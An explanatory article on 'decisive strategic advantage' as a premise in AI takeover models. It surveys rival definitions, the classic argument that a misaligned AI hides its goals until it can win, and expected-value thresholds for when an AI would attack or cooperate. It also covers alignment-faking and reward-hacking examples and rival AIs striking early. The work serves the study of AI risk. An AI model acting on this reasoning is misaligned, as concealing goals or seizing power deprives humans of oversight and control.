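# Decisive strategic advantage as a premise in models of AI takeover and conflict

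## What decisive strategic advantage means

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". He had in mind an AI project so far ahead of the rest that it, or the AI it had built, could determine the future alone. Much of the later writing on AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control of the world's future against humanity's will, assumes such a lead. Other work drops this assumption and examines how an AI and humanity would behave if each could hurt the other and neither could count on winning.

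*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), an online reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, splits Bostrom's argument into two questions: will any project attain a decisive strategic advantage, and will that project then use it to form a singleton? The term "singleton" is older than "decisive strategic advantage". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A dictatorship over the whole planet would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a friendly machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed nearly invisible. A world government with independent space colonies within reach of Earth would not qualify,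 because it would not control those colonies.

An actor can have the lead and choose not to use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s but did not use it to form a singleton. In *Superintelligent takeover*, Walker attributes this to "quintessentially human considerations". Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive lead would be more likely than a human group to use it.

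### Some vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues found that some experts use the term for a system that surpasses the brightest individual minds, while others use it for one that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. The difference matters here because a system that could outthink any single scientist might still lose a conflict with all of humanity and its armies.

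A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those its makers or humanity intended. It only has to pursue something that people would stop it from getting if they could, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale defines a fast takeoff as one that takes hours to weeks and a slow takeoff as one that takes months to years, and expects today's language models to produce a slow takeoff at best. The first project to begin a fast takeoff ends up far ahead of everyone else, but several projects can advance together during a slow one, which makes a decisive lead less likely.

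The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 40% chance of winning 100 units, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 40. An agent that cares only about expected value will prefer that gamble to a certain 30, but not to a certain 50. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Peace and a war that both sides regret can each be an equilibrium.

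A decisive advantage makes most of this analysis unnecessary. The holder's chance of winning is close to one and its expected losses are small, so it hardly matters what the other side does. Without such an advantage, each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

### An advantage over whom, and whose?

Whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage depends on everyone else's capabilities as well as its own. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, makes the same point about single skills, writing that how dangerous an AI's offensive ability is depends on the world's defences against it.

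Defence planners use "strategic advantage" to mean something much weaker. *Strategic advantage in a competitive age* (Black, Dascalu and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Europe study for the British Ministry of Defence that examined twelve historical cases, defines a position of strategic advantage as one in which an actor is more likely than others to achieve its objectives in a given contest. Some of these advantages are fleeting, because competitors counter them or shift the contest to areas where they are stronger. The study describes gaining advantage as a repeating cycle, whereas after a decisive advantage there is no later contest that the loser can win.

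The holder could be one AI, many AIs acting together, a company or a state, but not a technology. Grace points out that an AI program might, across all its copies, outperform the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because it may not be a "strategic unit". The copies do not form a single actor if a thousand firms and ministries run them for different purposes, which is how most technologies have spread.

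Even where there is a single actor, it can be hard to identify. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company follows the recommendations of its strategy AI, grows too powerful for society to stop, and becomes the dominant world power, though the AI formally only gives advice. Amadori and colleagues raise a similar doubt about states. A government might win a race to superintelligence and then lose the resulting advantage to whoever actually controls the system, perhaps an engineer who had hidden a backdoor in it.

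### What "decisive" requires

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage must be able to overcome any resistance the rest of the world can put up, and a modest edge in intelligence may not be enough. Takahashi (2023) argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that outmanoeuvring opponents requires predicting them, and that the computation this takes often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every further step of foresight multiplies the possibilities by ten, a machine with ten times the computing power can predict only one step further. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to be sure that nobody could outwit it. The argument is strongest where prediction relies on brute-force search, and a machine with better methods could avoid some of that computation. Still, it is a reason not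 to assume that a smarter agent would be unbeatable. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the same assumption in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, arguing that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power.

Pimpale requires that a decisive advantage defeat retaliation, especially nuclear retaliation, because winning is no use if the loser can still ruin the winner. Pimpale lists three conditions for retaliation to succeed. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order it, their forces must survive the first attack, and the strike must hit something the attacker cares about. An attacker who can prevent any one of these has little to fear. The third condition would apply unusually to an AI, which has no population of its own to lose but does have data centres and a power supply.

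A lead can also erode as rivals learn, copy and steal, so one that is overwhelming this year may be ordinary in three years. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields on which its security depends. According to Takahashi, imbalances of power tend to even out over some period, and a temporary lead becomes decisive only if its holder makes it permanent before that period ends. Luck could be enough, if an agent stumbled on extra resources at the right moment and the resulting imbalance became permanent.

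Finally, the holder has to be able to keep going afterwards. A human conqueror can usually take this for granted, because there are still people to run the farms and power stations. An AI cannot, so it might have the power to destroy without the power to dominate.

### Destroying and dominating

In 2025 the RAND Corporation published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" in *Scientific American*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they defined extinction as the death of every human being. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause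 extinction with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule out extinction by pathogens. Climate manipulation was a true extinction threat in principle, although it was unclear what part AI would play in it.

The team concluded that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail unless the AI met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough, and be able to carry on without humans to support it.

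Of these needs, carrying on without humans matters most for domination. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), once enough people had died the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". Electricity grids need crews and data centres need spare parts. An AI could therefore destroy civilisation without being able to survive afterwards. Nuclear-armed governments have been in roughly that position for decades, since they can destroy a great deal but none of them rules the world. The EA Forum entry accordingly suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, and that it might require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

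Extinction is also the wrong measure of domination. A month after the study came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. It gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in this way could still cause human extinction later.

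The reply is right that RAND tested for something harsher than loss of control, but the Dutch case is weaker than the ratio suggests. A German army was already in the country, and the occupation ended five years later because Germany had not beaten everyone else. Germany achieved local domination without becoming a singleton. The example also changes what an AI would need to sustain itself. A conqueror that keeps the population alive and obedient does not have to replace its engineers, but it relies on people who can stall, sabotage or strike, so its position is only as secure as its hold over them. A fully decisive advantage would last even if those people refused to cooperate.

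### Rival definitions

Bostrom's definition is demanding and also rather vague, and later writers have pulled it in different directions.

Sotala proposes a weaker threshold. An AI has a major strategic advantage once its technology and other strengths are enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, defined as serious harm to human well-being worldwide and ten million or more deaths. This covers an AI that destroys civilisation and perishes along with it, which would never have had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. The weaker threshold also does not require superintelligence. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Several parties can meet the threshold at once, so it identifies which parties are dangerous without determining which would win.

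Pimpale wants a test that analysts can apply to concrete cases. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and the plausible political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development. The reasoning is that such an actor will eventually dominate. An actor can gain this advantage without violence. For example, an enforceable treaty that pooled AI research in one international project would give it to the joint leadership of the countries in charge.

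The controversial part of this definition is that it includes the owner's willingness to use the advantage, which Bostrom deliberately left out. Pimpale argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as decisive. A terrorist group might be willing to use a weapon that would kill nearly everyone, while a democracy would not, so the same weapon could be decisive for one and worthless to the other. This definition works tolerably well for governments, whose habits are familiar, but less well for a misaligned AI, because nobody knows what it is willing to do. Bostrom's distinction between having an advantage and using it seems more useful there.

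Takahashi instead tightens the definition to having "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". This is close to what game theorists call a winning strategy, a plan that succeeds whatever the other side does. Takahashi's definition is the clearest of the definitions and the hardest to satisfy. It is also nearly impossible to verify, since opponents can invent moves that nobody has listed.

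One hypothetical case shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose an AI can cripple power grids around the world but runs on chips from factories that humans operate.

The AI has no decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition. It can do terrible damage, but its hardware will wear out, and the people who make the replacements can refuse to supply them. It could threaten a blackout to secure more chips. Carrying out the threat would also cut power to the factories, or at least turn their staff against it, so each side has leverage over the other.

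It may well have a major strategic advantage by Sotala's definition, depending on how long the power stays off. An outage of a few days would be unlikely to kill ten million people, but one that lasted for months and shut down water supplies, food distribution and hospitals might.

Pimpale's test gives the least obvious result, because the AI fails it by less than one might expect. Laboratories and data centres need electricity, so the AI could halt its rivals' progress for a while by cutting the power. But it also has to continue its own progress, and chip factories need electricity too. If it could black out everything except the factories and their suppliers, it would come closer to passing, but it would still depend on the workers inside. An AI that expected to shut down with the grid would also have little reason to attack it, unless it did not care about surviving.

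Takahashi's definition disposes of the case at once. The opponents have a move that the AI cannot counter, which is to stop making chips.

If the same AI had robots that could run the factories, it would still have to beat armed resistance and survive retaliation, but human workers could no longer threaten it by refusing to work. How soon that happens depends on robotics as much as on AI. RAND researchers have warned policymakers that a single software update could give a hostile AI physical control of millions of robots already in use.

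## Why some analyses assume it and others leave it out

In most early writing on AI takeover, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes, and takes over the world. Sotala accepts that this could happen, but admits that critics are right to distrust a scenario with so many specific details. A decisive strategic advantage is one of those details, and several later writers leave it out. Some do so because their theories don't apply to one-sided contests, and some because no law could affect the result of such a contest. Others doubt that any AI will get so far ahead, or think that AI could ruin humanity without such an advantage.

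### The classic takeover argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers build a misaligned AI.
2. The AI gains a large lead in capability over humanity and over any other AIs.
3. That lead gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Until then, the AI hides its goals and cooperates.
5. Once it is sure to win, it takes over.

The case for step 1 starts from how developers train AI. They cannot write a goal directly into a modern system, so they reward certain behaviour, and the system ends up with some goal that fits the rewards. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of an AI that learned to steer a boat in a racing game. It earned points for hitting balloons along the course, so instead of finishing the race it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few balloons repeatedly. Whatever goal an AI has, it can usually pursue that goal better if it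 has more resources and nobody switches it off, and that is enough to set it against its owners.

For step 2, Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes three ways an AI's power could jump faster than people could react. In a hardware overhang, computers are already more powerful than the human brain when somebody finds an algorithm that uses them well, so thousands or millions of AIs can suddenly run on cheap machines. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware and run on it, which lets them design the next generation in less time. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a smarter AI, which then designs an even smarter one. Any of these could set off the others. A rapid speed explosion requires factories that run mostly without people, because human workers would slow it down.

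Step 3, turning a lead in capability into a lead in power, is easy to overlook because the two look so alike. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat them separately. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for decades, and they regard loss of human control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Yet when they consider a US government project to dominate AI, they list turning its capability lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge, and leave how to do it as an open research question. Their case concerns a state, but an AI acting for itself would face the same challenge.

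Step 4 has some experimental support. Salib and Goldstein cite a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic produced a misaligned version of their model Claude. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. The study is evidence that an AI can follow such a plan, but much weaker evidence that one would come up with it unprompted, because the researchers made the model misaligned on purpose.

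### What changes if the AI is sure to win

An AI that expects to be certain of victory later has no reason to gamble now. The premise therefore implies that the AI will wait to attack until it cannot lose. Its good behaviour before then is almost no evidence that it is aligned, because a misaligned AI would act the same way as an aligned one. However, an AI that feared an attack by another AI might have to act sooner.

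Assuming a decisive strategic advantage also leaves little point in bargaining. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning an all-out conflict, and the fighting would destroy 1% of the resources at stake. The AI can then expect to get about 98% of the resources by attacking (0.99 × 0.99). People would have to offer it more than that to make peace attractive, which would leave them with less than 2%. Even that deal would be hard to enforce, because the AI could take the rest by force at any time.

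The premise also underlies the common warning that humanity must get AI alignment (giving AI the goals people intend) right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), defines that try as the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. Any takeover attempt before then would fail, so people are safe whatever an AI wants, but afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to attempt one. If it does, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. People may not know when that point has come, and passing it safely once would not guarantee their safety later, because somebody might then build a more powerful AI.

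Carlsmith adds that people can still learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI in an unsuccessful takeover attempt. Engineers also sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising where mistakes did less harm. The pessimistic conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that lessons from weaker AIs will not apply to an AI that could take over. Step 4 gives a reason to believe this, since a misaligned AI would try to pass every earlier test.

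### Low, moderate and high power

The philosopher Simon Goldstein leaves the premise out of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies theories of war between human groups to AI. Those theories try to explain why groups fight when both sides lose something by fighting. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's losses shrink towards zero, and there is no longer a puzzle to explain. At the other extreme, AIs much weaker than humans would pose little risk. Goldstein therefore studies AIs with roughly human-level power, which he describes as a wide "middle" of the range.

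This is a good reason to restrict a model, but it is not evidence about what will happen. Similarly, an economist who studies markets with several sellers has not shown that monopolies are rare. Goldstein's conclusions about war and peace apply if AI spends time in the middle range, but they do not predict how long it will stay there.

Salib and Goldstein, writing as a law professor and a philosopher, have a more practical motive. They sort AIs into three classes.

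Low-power AIs are those that people can reliably control, however badly the interests of the two conflict. One example is GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI could turn off instantly.

High-power AIs could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. They might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. This position is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

Moderate-power AIs have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but an all-out conflict could go badly for them. Salib and Goldstein describe them as roughly human-level, "with large error bars in both directions". An AI somewhat less intelligent than a person could qualify, because it could copy itself instantly and work around the clock.

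Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that an AI would have something to lose by going to war. They argue that these rights would change little for low-power AIs, which people could control anyway, and nothing for high-power AIs, where "we are dead either way." The rights could make a difference only for moderate-power AIs, which are able to do great harm but also have a reason to prefer a good peace.

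That reasoning works for choosing among laws about AI rights, but not for AI policy in general. Rights are useless against a high-power AI that already exists, but people could still decide not to build one, as Barnett and Scher recommend. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. Anyone who expects the middle period to be short could accept all three of Salib and Goldstein's classes and still think preventing the third matters far more than making peace with the second.

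### Slow progress and many rivals

Some writers drop the premise because they expect a slow takeoff, which would let rivals keep up. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that godlike AI won't arrive overnight, if it arrives at all. It examines an earlier stage, at which AI modestly exceeds human capability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. An AI at that stage could be enormously valuable and still have plenty of rivals that are nearly as good.

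Carlsmith thinks people should try to bring this situation about by keeping the rest of the world strong enough, relative to each AI, that no single one could ever take over. That means spreading power widely, including the power that comes from AI, and continually improving defences. But the defenders may have to be AIs as well, and people may end up depending on the many AIs they use to restrain one. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take superintelligent cybersecurity, and supervising an AI whose behaviour nobody understands might take another AI.

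For this reason Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

- **Unilateral:** one AI could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- **Coordination:** a group of AIs could take over by working together, and is able to do so.
- **Short-term correlation:** humanity would lose power if a set of AIs all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen even if their attempts came over a long period.

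Carlsmith is most hopeful about preventing a unilateral advantage. A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, though people could delay it by relying more on tools that are not agents, or by denying AIs the private channels they would need to conspire. Cutting those channels would not prevent a short-term correlation advantage, because a war, a natural disaster or the sight of one AI trying to seize power could make a similar attempt more attractive to many AIs at once. People have more time to respond to a long-term correlation advantage. If one AI escapes six months after another, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes, which they could hardly do if the escapes were a few days apart.

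No single person could take over the world without other people's help, but some large groups perhaps could. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort about those groups comes from trusting their values and how much from other obstacles to a takeover, and whether the same obstacles would hold back AIs.

Having many AIs could also give humanity allies. *The Polarity Problem* (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, 2023) compares a world with one dominant superintelligence to a world with many. If a single AI rules and there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, humanity has about a 10% chance of being safe. If there are many AIs and a tenth of them are aligned, people have some powerful advocates and might survive as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. This advantage depends on the AIs differing in whether they are aligned. Rival companies that used the same training methods could make the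 same mistake, and a million copies of one model would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned. If the AIs are all alike in this way, having many of them gives humanity no better chance of an aligned ally than having one. Rivalry makes it less likely that one AI will dominate, but it does much less to guarantee that humans keep any power.

### Disempowerment without a strike

Catastrophe may not require a decisive advantage. Sotala proposes a weaker threshold, a major strategic advantage. To reach it, an AI would need only what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as great skill in cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, and could be mediocre at everything else. A failed attack might also weaken institutions and leave governments less able to coordinate, so the next AI to get out of control could do more damage.

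An AI takeover may not involve an attack. In Sotala's gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AIs because the AIs are cheaper and better. The early systems are narrow, but upgrades make some of them generally intelligent, and in time they make all the decisions. People know this is risky but don't reverse it, because by then too much depends on the AIs, which are also profitable and good at giving people what they want. Once machines do the routine work, the remaining tasks need flexibility, so it also becomes increasingly profitable to build flexible AIs and put them in charge.

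Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AIs could become very good at meeting measurable targets, such as reported profits or reported crime, while the things people cared about got worse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and support. If AIs supplied these instead, institutions would have less reason to look after people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI risks, which come as a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse.

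Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay from a collection of expert views, predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course. It warns that humanity could then lose all power, either quickly to a rogue AI or more gradually.

It is less clear whether the gradual route avoids a decisive advantage or just reaches one slowly. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* includes it among four routes to a decisive advantage, but the later summary lists it under major strategic advantage. The answer probably depends on the stage. The AIs collectively have a decisive advantage only once people could not take back control even by accepting terrible losses, and it may be impossible to say when that point was reached. The gradual accounts do remove the concealment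 and the final strike, steps 4 and 5 of the classic argument, so people watching only for a plot would miss this kind of takeover.

### Today, for a while, or never

"There is no decisive strategic advantage" can mean that no AI has one today, that none will have one for a long middle period, or that none ever will. Anyone can check the first claim against what current systems can do. The second is a forecast of how fast AI will improve relative to everything else. The third covers every AI anyone will ever build and, if Carlsmith is right, every combination of them.

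These claims support different conclusions. If AIs lack the advantage today, developers can test them and correct mistakes, so not every new model release is humanity's only chance. But the model after next could still have the advantage. If the middle period is long, it is worth working out how to deter AIs, bargain with them and govern them by law, though these arrangements may stop working when the period ends. Only the claim that AIs will never gain the advantage supports expecting a permanent peace based on a balance of power.

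Salib and Goldstein's proposal shows how a conclusion about a moderate-power AI can fail once the AI gains more power. They describe a moderate-power AI that receives legal rights and keeps the peace because it gains more from peace than from war. It uses its rights to earn money, and the money to gain power, until it becomes a high-power AI. Peace is then no longer its better option, so it attacks. Salib and Goldstein argue that without rights the AI would have attacked sooner anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the war. They acknowledge that the delay could leave humanity worse off, because it would have had some chance in the early war and would have none in the later one.

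Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to stop an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. People could also increase their own power to retaliate, since what matters is how strong the AI is compared with humanity. Even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time would make an attack risky for the AI. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs will eventually be like two superpowers, each too strong for the other to risk a serious war. That hope assumes that AI will never gain a decisive advantage, which needs much stronger support than the claim that AI will have moderate power for a while.

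### How long the middle might last

The main objection to work on intermediate levels of AI capability is that AI might pass through them almost at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, popularized this argument. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains it with a timeline. Suppose the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial by comparison. An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might then match the average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein on January 2.

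AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects one version of the argument, the claim that human-level intelligence must be a very narrow band because the brains of the slowest and the cleverest people are almost identical. Similar construction does not guarantee similar performance. For example, one faulty part can make a car perform much worse than a nearly identical one.

Language models are also evidence against the one-day version, because for years they have been better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Yudkowsky has since agreed that the range of human ability was wider than he had thought, but pointed out that AI crossed it in less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years. That is a long time for a software company, but legislatures have often taken longer to regulate much simpler things.

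Salib and Goldstein have a different reply, which depends on an ambiguity in what "moderate power" means. They describe moderately powerful AIs by ability, as roughly human-level, and also by strategic position, as able to win a conflict but liable to lose it. An AI could quickly surpass human ability and remain in the same strategic position for years. To leave that position, it would have to be confident of winning with little loss and negligible risk. Its weapons would have to kill people while leaving the world's resources intact, and act too fast for the losers to wreck those resources out of spite. The AI would also need to have no further use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein think it could take a very long time to reach that point, since comparative advantage can make hiring people worthwhile even for an AI that does every job better.

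They are inconsistent about whether an AI must meet both of these conditions to be high-power. At one point either seems to be enough, but later the AI must neither fear conflict nor benefit from trade. The choice could lengthen or shorten the middle period by years. Their case for requiring both assumes that a war would kill the workers. But an AI that could win with little loss might keep its subjects alive and working, as Germany did in the Netherlands. If so, the usefulness of human labour would protect people from extermination but not from being ruled, and the middle period would end as soon as the AI could win with little loss.

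The best-known recent statement of the opposing view does not depend on a short middle period. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. On the book's website, in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they write that AI will eventually become smarter than humans, but that they don't know when. Their argument requires only that the middle period ends and that nothing people do during it changes the outcome.

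Critics have focused on the period before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A review of the book in Lawfare raises the question of what will happen in that period, and also whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, which is step 3 of the classic argument. One reader of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, complained that it implicitly assumed a very fast takeoff. The reader was willing to suppose that humanity would get two years with roughly human-level AIs and would almost certainly fail to solve the problem in that time, but objected that an argument that leaves out those two years is missing important steps.

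The objection is fair, but including the missing years in the analysis would not necessarily improve the outlook. People could use those years to study AIs that are dangerous but beatable, catch some failed takeover attempts and strengthen their defences, but they could also hand over factories, power grids and armies because the AIs ran them so well. Five years of such handovers might leave humanity weaker than a single year of serious preparation would.

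## When an AI that might lose would still attack

An AI in the middle range of power could attack people and lose. Whether it would take that chance depends on its odds of winning and on what it could expect from staying peaceful. People have some control over the latter.

Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. In response, Carl Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that these reasons are less likely to lead an AI to fight people for control if it could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity. Such an AI has less motive to fight because it is less likely to win. According to Shulman, its choice depends mainly on how much it values cooperation compared with a successful attack and a failed one.

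### The threshold

Let W be the value to the AI of winning, L the value of losing and C the value of cooperating, and let p be its chance of winning. An attack has an expected value of pW + (1 − p)L. The AI does better by attacking if this is more than C, which happens when

p > (C − L) / (W − L).

Suppose winning is worth 100 to an AI and losing is worth 0, because people would shut it down. If cooperating is worth 30, the AI should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 30%. If cooperating is worth 95, it needs a chance above 95%. An AI with a 60% chance of winning would therefore attack in the first case and cooperate in the second, even though its weapons are the same in both.

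The threshold can also be very low. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a misaligned AI that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, people will soon modify it or shut it down, so cooperation gives it almost none of what it wants. If cooperating is worth only 2, even a 3% chance of winning is worth taking. Harsher consequences for failure would raise the threshold. With C at 30, lowering L to −100 would raise it from 30% to 65%. But it is hard to threaten an AI with anything worse than the shutdown it already expects.

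Treating AIs better raises C, the value they get from cooperating, but this matters mainly when no AI has a decisive strategic advantage. An AI with a 99% chance of winning will attack unless C is above 99, so raising C from 10 to 90 would not change its decision. The same increase would stop an AI with a 50% chance of winning from attacking.

C must also include what the AI expects to gain by attacking later, so an AI with a 60% chance of winning today and a 99% chance next year has a strong reason to cooperate for now.

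### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

An AI might value a small share of the world's resources nearly as much as all of them. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) If the maximum is small enough to reach with a trillionth of the universe, the AI would rather have that trillionth for certain than a 10% chance of everything. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, the AI prefers the 10% chance.

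*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, and open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure. It concludes that extreme power would help with many open-ended goals more than moderate power would. An AI that only wants to have fun tonight would have little use for extreme power.

Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, goes further and argues that most goals would make an AI risk-averse about resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions. As part of the case, Salamon suggests that an AI that wants far more than the universe seems to contain might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and a thousand times the resources would not make it a thousand times better at those. The argument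 is ingenious but relies heavily on speculative physics. An AI that valued every extra paperclip equally and ignored such long shots would still be willing to gamble.

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to be risk-averse. Its example uses the formula u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much the AI values it. The first few hundred dollars provide most of the possible value. After that, u approaches a ceiling of 1, which it would not exceed even if the AI owned the whole universe.

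Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over, so an attempt is worth at most 0.5 to it. People offer it money to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It will accept if 0.51 × u is more than 0.5, where u is the utility of the payment. This requires an offer of about $394. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity would want more than half the universe. Even an AI with a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, which is far more willing to gamble, would accept about $3.94 million.

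In terms of Shulman's threshold, risk aversion makes C nearly as large as W while costing people very little. However, *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that this works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than victory. Because u cannot exceed 1, no sum would tempt an AI that had a 95% chance of winning and only 90% confidence that people would pay. The approach therefore fails for an AI with a decisive advantage, unless the AI trusts people almost completely. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, since the AI might steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

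Some unwanted preferences are easy to satisfy without any such training. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that leaving them unsatisfied needlessly creates an adversary. Its main example is an AI that largely wants to help and cannot yet disempower its developers. But it wants high scores so badly that it does sloppy safety research to get them. Giving it high scores regardless of the quality of its work might let it do the research properly.

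### Rivals and early attacks

An AI that expects to grow stronger can usually wait to attack. Sotala points out that this changes if another AI is also preparing to take over. Each month of preparation improves the first AI's chances, but it also gives the other AI another month to strike first.

Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of taking over now. If it waits, its chance will rise to 0.9, provided that no rival moves first. It thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that no rival will. Waiting therefore gives it a 0.18 chance of success (0.9 × 0.2), so it does slightly better by attacking now, even though it will probably lose.

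Rivals can also give an AI reason to attack even when people treat it well. Suppose people treat this AI so well that cooperating is worth 95 out of 100. Without rivals, it would need a 95% chance of winning before it attacked. But if there is an 80% chance that a rival will take over and leave it with nothing, cooperating is worth only 19 (0.2 × 95), while attacking immediately is worth 20. To prevent the attack, people would have to protect the AI from its rivals as well as treat it well.

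*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build misaligned AIs, none of them enormously capable. Each AI suspects that another is stronger and attacks despite poor odds, because it expects its odds to get worse. People contain the attacks, but some of the attacks do catastrophic damage first. An AI might also break away without trying to take over the world, just to be better able to resist stronger AIs. Sotala treats the scenario as one of many routes to catastrophe whose plausibility still needs evaluating.

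The arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that whichever rival moves first will win, but in Sotala's scenario the early attacks fail. If a rival's early attack had only a one-in-four chance of success, an AI that waited would have an 80% chance of still being in the contest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75). Its overall chance of winning would be 72%, compared with 20% if it attacked now. The failed attacks would probably put people on their guard and lower that 72%, but they would have to lower it a lot to make attacking now the better choice. So an AI has reason to attack early only if it thinks its rivals are much more likely to succeed than it is, and the desperate AIs can't all be right in believing this about one another.

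### One AI on top or several

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first powerful AI would be able to eliminate the second. Their basic model uses three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, how long the second AI needs to prepare a defence, and how far the second AI lags behind the leader. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

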